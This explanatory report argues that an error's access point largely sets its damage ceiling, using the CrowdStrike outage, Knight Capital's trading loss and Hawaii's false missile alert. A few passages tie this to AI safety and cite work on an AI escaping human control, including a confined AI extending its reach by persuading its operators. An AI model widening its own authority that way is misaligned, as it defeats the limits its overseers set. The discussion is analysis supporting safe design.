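# Does an error's access point, rather than the actor's intelligence or goals, set the damage it does?

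## What does it mean to say that access sets the damage?

On 19 July 2024 a faulty content file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes through its order router, a program that sends orders to stock exchanges. On 13 January 2018 an officer of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false missile warning to phones across the state.

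Nobody in these accidents was trying to do harm, and nobody showed unusual ability. People usually judge how dangerous an actor is by its intelligence and goals, and on both counts these actors would have looked harmless. But they all had direct access to important systems. A program in the core of the operating system read the file, the router was connected directly to the exchanges, and the officer sat at the controls of a statewide alarm. The conclusion that access determines the damage, and that ability and aims hardly matter, combines several claims, some stronger than others.

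Some researchers propose to make AI safe by building myopic agents, which consider only immediate results or results within one episode (a single bounded task or run). Others propose non-agentic AI, built to answer or predict without pursuing goals of its own. Both proposals change the actor but don't, by themselves, change its access point.

### Access points and blast radius

Suppose each flat in a block of forty has its own fuse box, and a main switch in the basement cuts the power to all of them. A resident who wants to change a light fitting goes to turn off the power and leaves the wrong switch off. If that switch is in the flat's own fuse box, the worst result is a thawed freezer in the resident's kitchen. But the same mistake at the main switch, made for the same purpose, can thaw forty freezers and stop the lift between floors.

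The fuse box and the main switch are access points, or places in a system from which an action takes effect. Each has a damage ceiling, the worst outcome that an action from there can cause. The blast radius is the harm that one failure or wrong action does cause, measured in people, machines, money or time. If a resident cuts the main switch and restores it six minutes later, the blast radius is small even though the switch's damage ceiling is high. Capability is how well the actor can understand, plan and carry out tasks, so an electrician has more of it here than most residents. (In computer security, the word has an older meaning, a kind of access ticket, which this report does not use.) Intent is the outcome the actor is trying to bring about, such as installing a new lamp or cutting power to the building.

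The phrase "blast radius" comes from explosives, and engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, often use it. *Blast Radius* (2021), a blog post about cloud outages, describes a December 2020 keynote in which the AWS executive Peter DeSantis explained a change in the company's backup power. Large battery units had needed their own room, and a failure there could affect a lot of equipment. AWS put a small unit in every rack instead.

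The phrase reflects an engineering habit of treating the size of a failure as a separate problem from its frequency. Brooker, Chen and Ping (2020) write in *Millions of Tiny Databases* that AWS works to make outages rare and short, and also to reduce the number of customers each one affects. They trace the design of one AWS database to an accident on 21 April 2011, when somebody carried out a network change incorrectly and 13% of the storage volumes in one "availability zone" became unreachable. AWS builds these zones to fail separately, and no two share a power supply or a core network (All Things Distributed, *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS*, 2018). But the storage servers in the damaged zone kept retrying their requests to a coordinating service that the whole region used. The load overwhelmed that service and affected customers outside the zone, so the possible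 damage was greater than the separation between zones had suggested.

The replacement database is split into many small cells, each serving a few clients. If a bad instruction crashes every machine in one cell, the other cells are meant to keep running. The split reduces how much a bad instruction can bring down, though it doesn't make bad instructions rarer.

Some access points are hard to split up. *Blast Radius* describes two outages in late 2020 in which login services failed, at Microsoft for about five hours and at Google for about 50 minutes. At Google, an automated quota system had cut the capacity of the central identity service. Even a service that didn't require outside users to log in, such as the one supplying fonts, stopped working because it had to log in to other Google services. A company could run several independent login databases, but they might disagree, or lag behind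 one another when somebody's access changed. Splitting the database would reduce the most damage one error could do, but it would also cause more small errors.

The term "blast radius" is used in different ways. Amazon Web Services (2025), in slides on cell-based design, defines it as the "maximum impact that might be sustained", which this report calls the damage ceiling. When somebody argues from an accident, the ceiling has to be distinguished from the actual damage, because an accident may do little damage either because the ceiling was low or because someone stopped it in time.

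### Least privilege, permission and authority

The idea that access sets the damage goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They set out eight principles for controlling who may do what on a shared computer. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should have only the access its task needs. Although the paper is about security, the first reason they give for this rule is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They add that it reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended or improper uses of privilege less likely.

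Another of the eight principles requires two keys held by different people, so that no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" can open the lock. That list includes both honest mistakes and deliberate wrongdoing. A second padlock on the basement door stops both a confused resident and a vindictive one, as long as the person with the other key is neither confused nor vindictive. Saltzer and Schroeder presented the principles as lessons from experience and called them warnings rather than absolute rules. They did not measure how much damage least privilege prevents.

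They also left open what counts as a privilege. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro distinguished permission from authority. Permission is what an actor is allowed to do directly. Authority covers every effect an actor can cause, whether directly or through other programs or people. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, and nobody has broken a rule. Similarly, in the block of flats, a resident with no key to the basement has no permission to touch the main switch, but if the caretaker will cut the power for anyone who telephones, that resident has authority over the power to forty flats.

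Miller and Shapiro think it is unclear whether "least privilege" should mean least permission or least authority, and they call the difference enormous. Their best-known example is the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a score. On an ordinary operating system, though, it can do everything its user can. It could search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. According to *The Structure of Authority* (2005), a later paper on the same theme, a corrupted Solitaire with only the access it needs "might be annoying, but not a threat".

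Two ways of copying a file on a Unix system differ in the same way. One command receives the names of the two files and opens them itself, so it needs the user's access to every file the user might name. With the other, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the copying program, which needs access only to those two. The result is identical, and neither program is cleverer. But a fault in the first could affect all of the user's files, while a fault in the second could affect only two if the system enforced the narrower access.

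The damage ceiling depends on authority rather than permission, because harm done through a caretaker is still harm. Authority is harder to determine, since it depends on how every person and program in between behaves. Miller and Shapiro describe a cautious method that considers only who may contact whom and assumes that anything that can be passed on will be. This method can reliably rule out a particular harm, but otherwise it shows only that the harm might be possible. Knowing more about the people and programs in between, for example that the caretaker always checks with the landlord, gives a tighter limit, but only for as long as they keep behaving that way. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and the limits on both in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

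An actor's access includes any access it can obtain. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to learn whether a user named O'Hara could read a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on upwards. Similarly, a resident who knows which hook the basement key hangs on could do more damage than one would expect from the list of keyholders.

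### A simple model

Let *p* be the probability that an actor makes an error in some task, and let *A* be the damage ceiling of the access point. When an error happens its severity falls somewhere between nothing and *A*, so it can be written as *f* × *A*, where *f* is the average share of the ceiling that an error reaches, a number from 0 to 1. Then:

expected loss = *p* × *f* × *A*

The access point determines *A*, but the actor's traits can affect *p* and *f*. They can affect *p* because a skilled actor may err less often, and *f* because a skilled actor may notice an error sooner and a malicious one may aim for the worst outcome.

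Suppose nobody in the block would ever leave the power off for more than a day. The ceiling at a single fuse box is then one flat without power for one day, or one flat-day, and the ceiling at the main switch is forty flat-days. A clumsy resident gets the switches wrong one time in ten and an electrician one time in a thousand, and we assume for now that every mistake lasts the full day. The expected loss is 0.1 flat-days with the resident at the fuse box and 0.04 with the electrician at the main switch, so the electrician is the smaller risk on average despite a ceiling forty times as high. Once each has made a mistake, though, the electrician's cuts off power for forty flat-days and the resident's for one.

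If the electrician hears shouting on the stairs and restores the power after six minutes, the forty flats lose about 0.17 flat-days of power, less than the full flat-day lost through the clumsy resident's mistake. So even after the error, the actor's traits can outweigh the access point if they change *f* enough.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make much the same division in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They separate an AI system's capabilities and tendencies from the setting in which people deploy it, its permissions, and its affordances, meaning the actions and resources it has available for affecting the world. They argue that a malfunction is not necessarily more likely in a high-stakes setting, but is likely to have worse consequences. In the model's terms, *p* may stay the same while *A* rises. They add that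 such settings tend to be complex and leave little time to respond, so a malfunction spreads more easily. If that is right, *f* also depends partly on the access point, because even a good electrician who needs six minutes to respond cannot prevent damage that is complete after one.

Intent seems to affect *f* too. The login failures at Microsoft and Google ended within hours. When Stanford University discovered in 2013 that an intruder had got into its login server, it decided it could trust nothing on the network and secretly built a complete replacement, according to *Blast Radius*. The comparison is loose because the organisations and their systems differed, but an outage ends when the service comes back, whereas an intruder may have left something behind.

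The model's weakest assumption is that *A* does not depend on the actor. This holds when *A* is zero, because capability then adds nothing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. But Bengio and colleagues also note that an AI confined to an isolated computer still has some affordances, because it can talk to its operators. Similarly, a persuasive resident can get more out of the caretaker than a shy one with the same keys. Capability can therefore raise authority while permission stays fixed, and Bengio and colleagues expect greater capability to increase both the likelihood of losing control of an AI and the severity if it happens. The ceiling on damage is fixed only if the actor cannot extend its own reach, or if the ceiling already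 accounts for the ways it could.

### Three versions of the claim

"Access sets the damage" can mean at least three things, and the sections that follow test the evidence against each.

The weakest version of the claim is that access caps the damage. This is hard to deny, since the cap is by definition the worst that an action from that point can do. Its practical use depends on whether anyone can work out the cap beforehand and whether the cap then stays the same. AWS's engineers had drawn firm boundaries before April 2011, but the harm crossed one of them through a shared service. O'Hara might change the cap by editing the list.

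A stronger version is that, once an error has happened, access explains the size of the damage better than the actor's traits do. This holds only where the ceiling, *A*, varies more than the fraction of it that actors reach, *f*. It failed with the quick electrician, where *f* varied more. Three famous accidents cannot settle this, because they are famous for their size and because none of them involved a malicious or brilliant actor to compare with the ordinary ones. Better evidence would come from comparing different actors at the same access point, or similar actors at different ones.

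If *f* and *A* stay the same, a hundredfold drop in *p* cuts the expected loss a hundredfold. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that the actor's traits make no difference to risk. Stix and colleagues do not hold that version either. They concentrate on access because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would let an AI escape human control, or at what level, while a developer can restrict permissions today. Harmless actors did enormous damage in the accidents, but this shows only that harmlessness did not keep the damage small on those three days. It does not show that harmlessness is worth nothing, because the actors' traits may have affected how many other days passed without an error, which is a question about *p*.

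## How did one content file crash 8.5 million Windows computers?

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Every protected machine runs a program called the sensor, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it new descriptions of how attackers behave. CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 of these content updates a day. On 19 July 2024, one of them contained a rule that the sensor could not process. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault of this kind stops the whole computer. In an ordinary program, the same fault would usually have closed only that program.

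### Kernel mode and user mode

A processor running Windows switches between user mode, where applications such as browsers run, and kernel mode, where the kernel and many drivers run. Drivers are programs that connect Windows to hardware or add low-level functions. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that Windows gives each application a private range of memory addresses, so one application cannot change the data of another or of the operating system. If an application crashes, everything else keeps running. But all code in kernel mode shares a single range of addresses, so drivers are not isolated from each other or from Windows itself.

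If a program running in user mode tries to read from an address where there is no memory, Windows can close the program, and the user can open it again. If code running in kernel mode makes the same error, Windows has no safe way to remove only the faulty code, so it halts the machine and shows a blue error screen. Microsoft (2007) lists invalid reads among the causes of these halts. Windows and its drivers also halt the machine deliberately when continuing could corrupt data.

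### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The fault was in Falcon for almost five months before it caused harm. On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which could look for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. When a program creates a pipe, the sensor gathers a list of values describing the event, and its Content Interpreter compares them with patterns in a file from CrowdStrike. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this type of rule had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

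Nobody noticed the missing value because the interpreter did not look it up when field 21 of a rule held a wildcard, which matches anything. Every rule in CrowdStrike's fixed set of 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in that field, as did the first rules that customers received. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records one release on 5 March, after a stress test, and three more between 8 and 24 April, all of which worked as expected.

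On 19 July CrowdStrike added two more rules about named pipes, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. Before the release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new file, Channel File 291, against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and the file passed. CrowdStrike did not test the new rule in the interpreter, where the missing value would have shown up.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, and each machine that received it crashed at the next notification about a named pipe. The sensor made a list of 20 addresses, each pointing to a piece of text, and the interpreter tried to use a 21st entry, past the end of the list. This is an out-of-bounds read. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, that position held a number that was not a valid memory address. The code checked only that the number was not zero, then tried to read from that address, and Windows halted.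 A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one on 25 July.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that had kept crashing on restart, because the file was saved to disk and the sensor's driver loads early when Windows starts. Some ran long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting, because a wired connection comes up faster than WiFi.

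Someone had to repair the remaining machines in person. According to Microsoft's support page *KB5042421*, they had to hold the power button to switch the machine off, start it in safe mode (a reduced version of Windows), find the CrowdStrike folder, delete every file whose name matched Channel File 291, and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key and a second device to look it up. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update, and that number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

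### A data file with a driver's authority

Channel File 291 had a name ending in ".sys", like a Windows driver, but CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) points out that it was not a driver, and the company's later reports describe it as configuration data. The file had no permissions and could not itself open another file or stop a computer. It affected computers through the driver that read it, which ran in the kernel and used a number from the file to choose which memory to read. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the file had authority without permission, and nobody at CrowdStrike had meant to give it the authority to crash a computer.

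CrowdStrike controlled releases of sensor code much more tightly than releases of content files. It tested each new sensor version on its own machines, then released it to early adopters and later to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike checked new content files with the Content Validator, then sent them "to all customers in one session", as Meyers told the U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Customers who stayed on an older sensor could not delay content files in the same way, and escaped the crash only if their sensor was older than version 7.11.

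Microsoft also certified each sensor release, using tests that included the newest channel files at the time. Those tests could not include the file CrowdStrike released in July. The driver's behaviour depended on its input, so certifying it in February did not guarantee that it would handle that file safely.

### Why the damage was so large

The accident involved two access points. The first was the kernel of each computer, where a faulty driver could crash the whole machine. A crash on one office desktop would have been only a nuisance, but the second access point, CrowdStrike's update channel, spread the fault to millions of computers.

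Computers running Linux or macOS do not use Channel File 291, so the fact that they kept working is weak evidence about whether their kernels would have coped better. Windows computers that had the same sensor but were offline during the 78 minutes when the file was available are a closer comparison to those that crashed. They had the same driver, with the same hidden fault and the same position in the kernel, but did not crash because they never received the file.

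Four earlier releases of named-pipe rules had gone through the same channel to the same kernel driver without trouble. CrowdStrike was sending out 10 to 12 content updates a day, or roughly 4,000 a year, and Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, said that the company had gone a decade without an incident like this one. High access evidently did not make errors frequent. In the model's terms, the damage ceiling, *A*, was very high throughout, while the probability of an error, *p*, was low.

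Early loading prolonged the damage. If the machines had restarted normally after one crash, they could have downloaded the correction, and most of the disruption might have ended that morning. Because they kept crashing, recovery depended on how quickly people could get to them. At the hearing, Representative Ezell of Mississippi said that in rural areas it could have taken days for the right technician to arrive.

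CrowdStrike sent the file to all customers at once, so the first crashes came too late to serve as a warning to the others. It now releases content in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers can also delay an update further or refuse it. These changes hardly affect *A*, since a file can eventually reach nearly all the same machines, but they should reduce *f*, the share of the ceiling that an error reaches. Staged release works best for faults like this one, which appear almost immediately. A fault that took weeks to appear could pass every stage. Customers who delay an update also go without the latest information about threats.

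In a statement for the hearing, Representative Swalwell of California recalled that another security company, Symantec, had also caused blue screens with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in stages, built a way to restore computers automatically to a working state, and took code out of the kernel. Those changes address simultaneous delivery, difficult recovery and code running in the kernel, all of which made the CrowdStrike outage worse.

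The last factor was who used CrowdStrike. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It attributed the broad effects to CrowdStrike's use by organisations that run many critical services. According to Meyers, the customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and 43 of the 50 US states.

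Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services, identified disruptions at 124 of these 499 companies and modelled their losses using its data on past outages and the cost of interrupted business. The estimate leaves out knock-on losses and companies outside the Fortune 500, so the worldwide cost was probably higher. It was also published within a week of the outage, by a company that sells insurance against such events.

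The losses varied widely by industry. The outage hit every airline in the Fortune 500 and about three-quarters of the top healthcare companies and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) reports average losses ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Some of that 24-fold difference must come from the size of the companies and the number of machines they had. But the file and the driver were the same everywhere, so the position in the kernel cannot explain the difference. The damage an access point allows depends partly on what people use the machines for, which cannot be determined from the software alone.

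The 19 July outage was enormous, but it could have been worse. The fault made the driver read from a wrong address, while a driver that writes to a wrong address can damage other programs' data. Deleting one file was enough to repair a machine, and CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not exploit the bug. Someone who sent a malicious update through such a channel could try to do far more than crash computers.

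### Why security software runs in the kernel

Least privilege would suggest keeping as much of Falcon as possible out of the kernel, but Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* explains why security companies run code there. A kernel driver can see activity across the whole system, such as a program starting or a file changing, and can block it. It can load early enough to catch malicious software that starts before any user-mode program. It may also be faster for some work, such as analysing heavy network traffic.

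Running in the kernel also makes a security product harder to switch off. Attackers who break into a computer often try to disable its security software first, perhaps with an administrator's rights. Meyers argued at the hearing that a product needs visibility into the kernel to detect this, and that securing an operating system without kernel access would be very difficult. Removing that access would reduce the damage from vendors' errors like CrowdStrike's, but might increase the damage from attacks.

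Microsoft describes a compromise in which a small driver collects data and blocks threats, while the rest of the product handles updates and reads content files in user mode, where a failed program can restart. Microsoft made a similar change to Windows when it moved the code that reads font files out of the kernel. CrowdStrike responded that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver. Microsoft's design is compatible with that view because it keeps a driver. On 19 July, Falcon failed while reading a content file, one of the jobs that Microsoft would move to user mode. There, the fault would probably have stopped part of Falcon and left the computer running.

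Apple has gone further, phasing out kernel extensions in favour of ones that run in user space, according to the blog post *Bob and Alice in Kernel-land*. The post doubts that this approach would suit Windows, arguing that Apple's limited interface for security tools is good enough only for a system that attackers do not prioritise.

Microsoft has since moved in the same direction. SecurityWeek reported Microsoft's plan to let some security companies try a platform for running their products outside the kernel, along with a requirement that companies in its partner programme release updates gradually. TecStudio's *Windows 11 vai permitir antivírus fora do kernel para reduzir telas azuis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft released interfaces that let antivirus products monitor Windows from user mode. Maldonado's *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* (2026) reports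 that Microsoft's own Defender, the security company ESET and Falcon all have dates tied to the change. A product outside the kernel can do less damage to each machine, but its update channel still reaches every customer, so a faulty file could still disable protection on many machines at once.

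## How did an order router lose Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes?

In 2011 and 2012, the American broker Knight Capital carried out about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and one of its programs, an order router called SMARS, accounted for about 1% or more of the whole market. On 1 August 2012, SMARS received 212 small orders from Knight's customers. It filled them but kept trading for about 45 minutes as if they were still unfilled.

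The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### How a customer's order reaches an exchange

Only brokers and dealers can be members of an American stock exchange, as the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains, so ordinary investors must send their orders through a broker. A broker with direct market access has computers connected to the exchanges, and an order from those computers can become a trade within milliseconds. (The SEC also uses "direct market access" more narrowly, for customers who send orders electronically through a broker's systems.) The broker is legally responsible for every order that carries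 its identifier.

The shares a customer wants are often spread over several exchanges. Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares, and one exchange has 300 on offer at the best price while another has 500. The router splits off two child orders from the customer's parent order, one for 300 shares and one for 500. When the exchanges report that both trades are complete, the router subtracts 800 from 1,000 and looks for the remaining 200. Without that running count, it could keep buying for as long as anyone would sell.

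### Old code on the eighth server

Knight stopped using Power Peg, an old SMARS function, in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted filled shares to an earlier step in SMARS. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, and nobody retested it. The defect did no harm for seven years because no orders activated Power Peg.

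The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part, and intended it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

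SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few at a time, and a technician missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and it had no written procedure for installing code on SMARS, although other groups in the firm had one. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the accident.

Knight had released its code in stages, a precaution CrowdStrike adopted for its content files only after its outage. The staged release did not expose the fault because the orders that would trigger it began to arrive only when the exchange's programme opened.

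Knight had one warning before the market opened on 1 August. Between about 8:01 and the opening at 9:30, orders for pre-market trading triggered 97 automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

### Four million trades from 212 orders

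When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders in rapid succession. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it did not pass this to SMARS.

Over about 45 minutes, the defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 trades a second, with an average of roughly 100 shares per trade.

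Knight was left with the trades its customers had not ordered. When the trading stopped, it owned about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, having sold shares it did not own and would have to buy. It lost over $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute of trading and more than $2 million for each of the small orders that set it off.

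The router lost money partly because, as The Register (2012) described it, it repeatedly bought at the price sellers were asking and sold at the lower price buyers were offering. In shares of the electricity company Exelon, this meant losing 15 cents a share each time. Knight's orders also moved prices. The SEC found that in 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

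Knight then had to sell the positions quickly. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount, and INSEAD Knowledge also attributed losses to a rushed sale. Knight therefore did not lose all of the money while the router was running, and $10 million a minute is only an average.

Knight first announced a loss of $440 million and later reported it as $461.1 million before tax (Knight Capital Group, 2012). To survive, the firm sold a majority stake to a group of investors for $400 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software*.

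### Why the checks did not stop the router

Knight checked orders for errors in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled some orders inside the firm, but all of these checks came before the orders reached SMARS, its router. The customers' 212 orders were unremarkable, and the error entered later, inside the router. Knight had no adequate control between the router and the exchanges, not even one that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

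One limit did stop the router from pricing child orders more than 9.5% beyond the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. But it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were. Even if it had, it would have missed most of the bad trades, because their prices were within the limit.

A price check works better against a single mispriced order than against a fault like Knight's. In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen. The SEC noted that an automatic comparison with the market price would have blocked that order. At Knight, a single child order could look normal, and the fault was visible only in the total.

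The exchanges' safeguards also depended on prices. Circuit breakers pause trading in a stock after its price moves sharply, and other rules let exchanges cancel obviously mistaken trades. The Industry Working Group (2012), a group of exchanges, brokers and investment firms, wrote to the SEC that prices had not moved enough for either to help, despite the abnormal volume. According to Bloomberg News, the NYSE reviewed trades in 140 stocks and cancelled only those at least 30% away from the opening price. These were in six stocks, and Knight had to honour the rest of the trades.

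Knight also had a program called PMON that added up the firm's positions. Trades that SMARS could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account with a limit of $2 million, and senior staff saw a large position building up there as soon as the market opened. But PMON recorded trades only after they happened and had no connection to the systems that sent orders, so it could not block new orders. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, which staff had to know by heart. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly trace them.

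The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit. One of Knight's trading groups had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a set amount, but SMARS had nothing similar.

Someone could have estimated the maximum damage beforehand, and the SEC had published a similar calculation in January 2010. If a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC used this example to argue for a rule requiring brokers to block such orders automatically. The rule came into force in 2011, and Knight reviewed its systems for compliance. Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. It later paid $12 million to settle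 the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Forty-five minutes without an off switch

NYSE officials noticed the strange trading within minutes. They called Knight at about 9:35 and had to call several times before deciding to shut the firm off, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Market insiders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that trading firms typically have a simple command that halts all trading at once, and they could not understand why Knight had not used one.

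Knight had no procedure for such an incident and had not told its technical staff when to disconnect a faulty system. The staff looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading, and Bloomberg News reported that they searched eight sets of software before they found it. They could have stopped the damage by disconnecting SMARS before they knew the cause.

In one attempt to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so incoming orders with the flag now triggered it there too. The SEC did not estimate how much this added to the loss.

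*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists automated rollback, a return to the previous version of the software, among the controls needed in light of the Knight case. Rollback works when the previous version is sound, but Knight's contained the fault. An automatic rollback could have spread the fault to the other servers even faster, unless it also switched off the flag.

Silver-Greenberg and colleagues also report that trading volume on the NYSE that morning was 12% above the recent average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third. It peaked at about six times the average at 9:58, then dropped sharply. If Knight had disconnected SMARS when the exchange called at 9:35, five minutes of losses at the average rate would have totaled about $50 million, and probably less because trading was still building up.

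So the same fault, in the same router with the same connections, could have cost a ninth as much or less. In the model's terms, the damage ceiling, *A*, would have been the same, but *f*, the share of that ceiling the error reached, kept growing until someone stopped it. Access still affected how much damage each minute did. A clerk phoning in mistaken orders for 45 minutes could have made perhaps a few dozen trades, and a colleague would have had time to intervene after the first few.

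### The same loop with less access

In a test system, Power Peg would have sent its orders to a simulated exchange. It could have made four million trades there without losing a dollar, and the programmers would have seen that it never stopped. Knight had already lost money by using test data in the live market. One weekend in October 2011, it used the data to rehearse disaster recovery. On Monday morning, a trading desk mistakenly kept using the data to generate price quotes after the market opened, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

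This accident is better evidence that access matters than the size of the August loss is. The test data was harmless in the weekend exercise but cost Knight money once quotes based on it reached real buyers and sellers. Nobody had to become less able or more malicious for that to happen. But Knight treated the accident as a problem with one system. It restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a list, without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

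All eight servers had the same access to the exchanges when the market opened, but only one sent bad orders. Access made the technician's slip expensive but did not cause it. A second technician checking the work could have reduced *p*, the probability of an error, without changing what SMARS was able to do.

A limit on total exposure would have left Power Peg connected to the exchanges but capped the positions it could build. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so a $100 million limit would have stopped SMARS from sending orders after about 40 seconds at that pace. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final positions, and at the same rate it would have lost about $7 million. This estimate is rough, since orders already on their way could still have gone through, and a smaller position would have been easier to sell. The Industry Working Group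 proposed that exchanges impose a limit of this kind on each broker, and reported that preliminary data indicated it would have helped in recent incidents.

The limit would miss a program stuck in a loop of buying and selling the same shares. The program could lose money on every round trip, but the group's measure subtracts sales from purchases in each stock, so its measured exposure would stay near zero. The group also considered limits based on volume, which might catch this.

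A low limit can also stop legitimate trading. Gulf News' *Kill switches proposed for trading exchanges* reported that the exchange operator Bats supported an automatic cut-off but worried about separate limits at each exchange. If brokers moved their orders from an exchange with a technical problem to another, the second exchange might mistake the extra orders for a fault and cut the brokers off.

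## How could one officer send a false missile alert to all of Hawaii?

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii sounded an alarm and showed "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." No missile was coming. An officer of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had sent the alert during a drill, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it over the same system. The software had carried out the officer's command, whereas the accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital began with faulty code.

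### How an alert reaches phones, television and radio

The agency staffs a room called the State Warning Point at all hours. Hara (2018) explains in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* that U.S. Pacific Command, the region's military headquarters, warns this room of a missile over an encrypted telephone. An officer then opens a web application, picks a message and submits it to a gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) operates. The gateway passes the message to one system for mobile phones and another for radio and television.

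*Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone companies, describes the rest of the route. Mobile carriers generally use cell broadcast, which reaches every compatible phone in an area at once instead of texting them one by one. Radio and television stations collect alerts from the gateway over the internet. They also monitor each other's broadcasts, so an alert on one station can trigger the same alert on another.

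The FCC's first stated goal for these systems is to let authorities notify the public rapidly. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told senators that the four national carriers and most broadcasters in Hawaii relayed the false alert within seconds, and that neither system lets a carrier or station question an alert. In a real attack, a station that stopped to check with the agency would use up time its listeners needed to find shelter.

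The officer therefore had permission to submit a message to one gateway, and that was enough to put it on most of the phones, televisions and radios in the state. The companies in between accepted alerts only from authorised agencies, but passed them on without checking that the threat was real.

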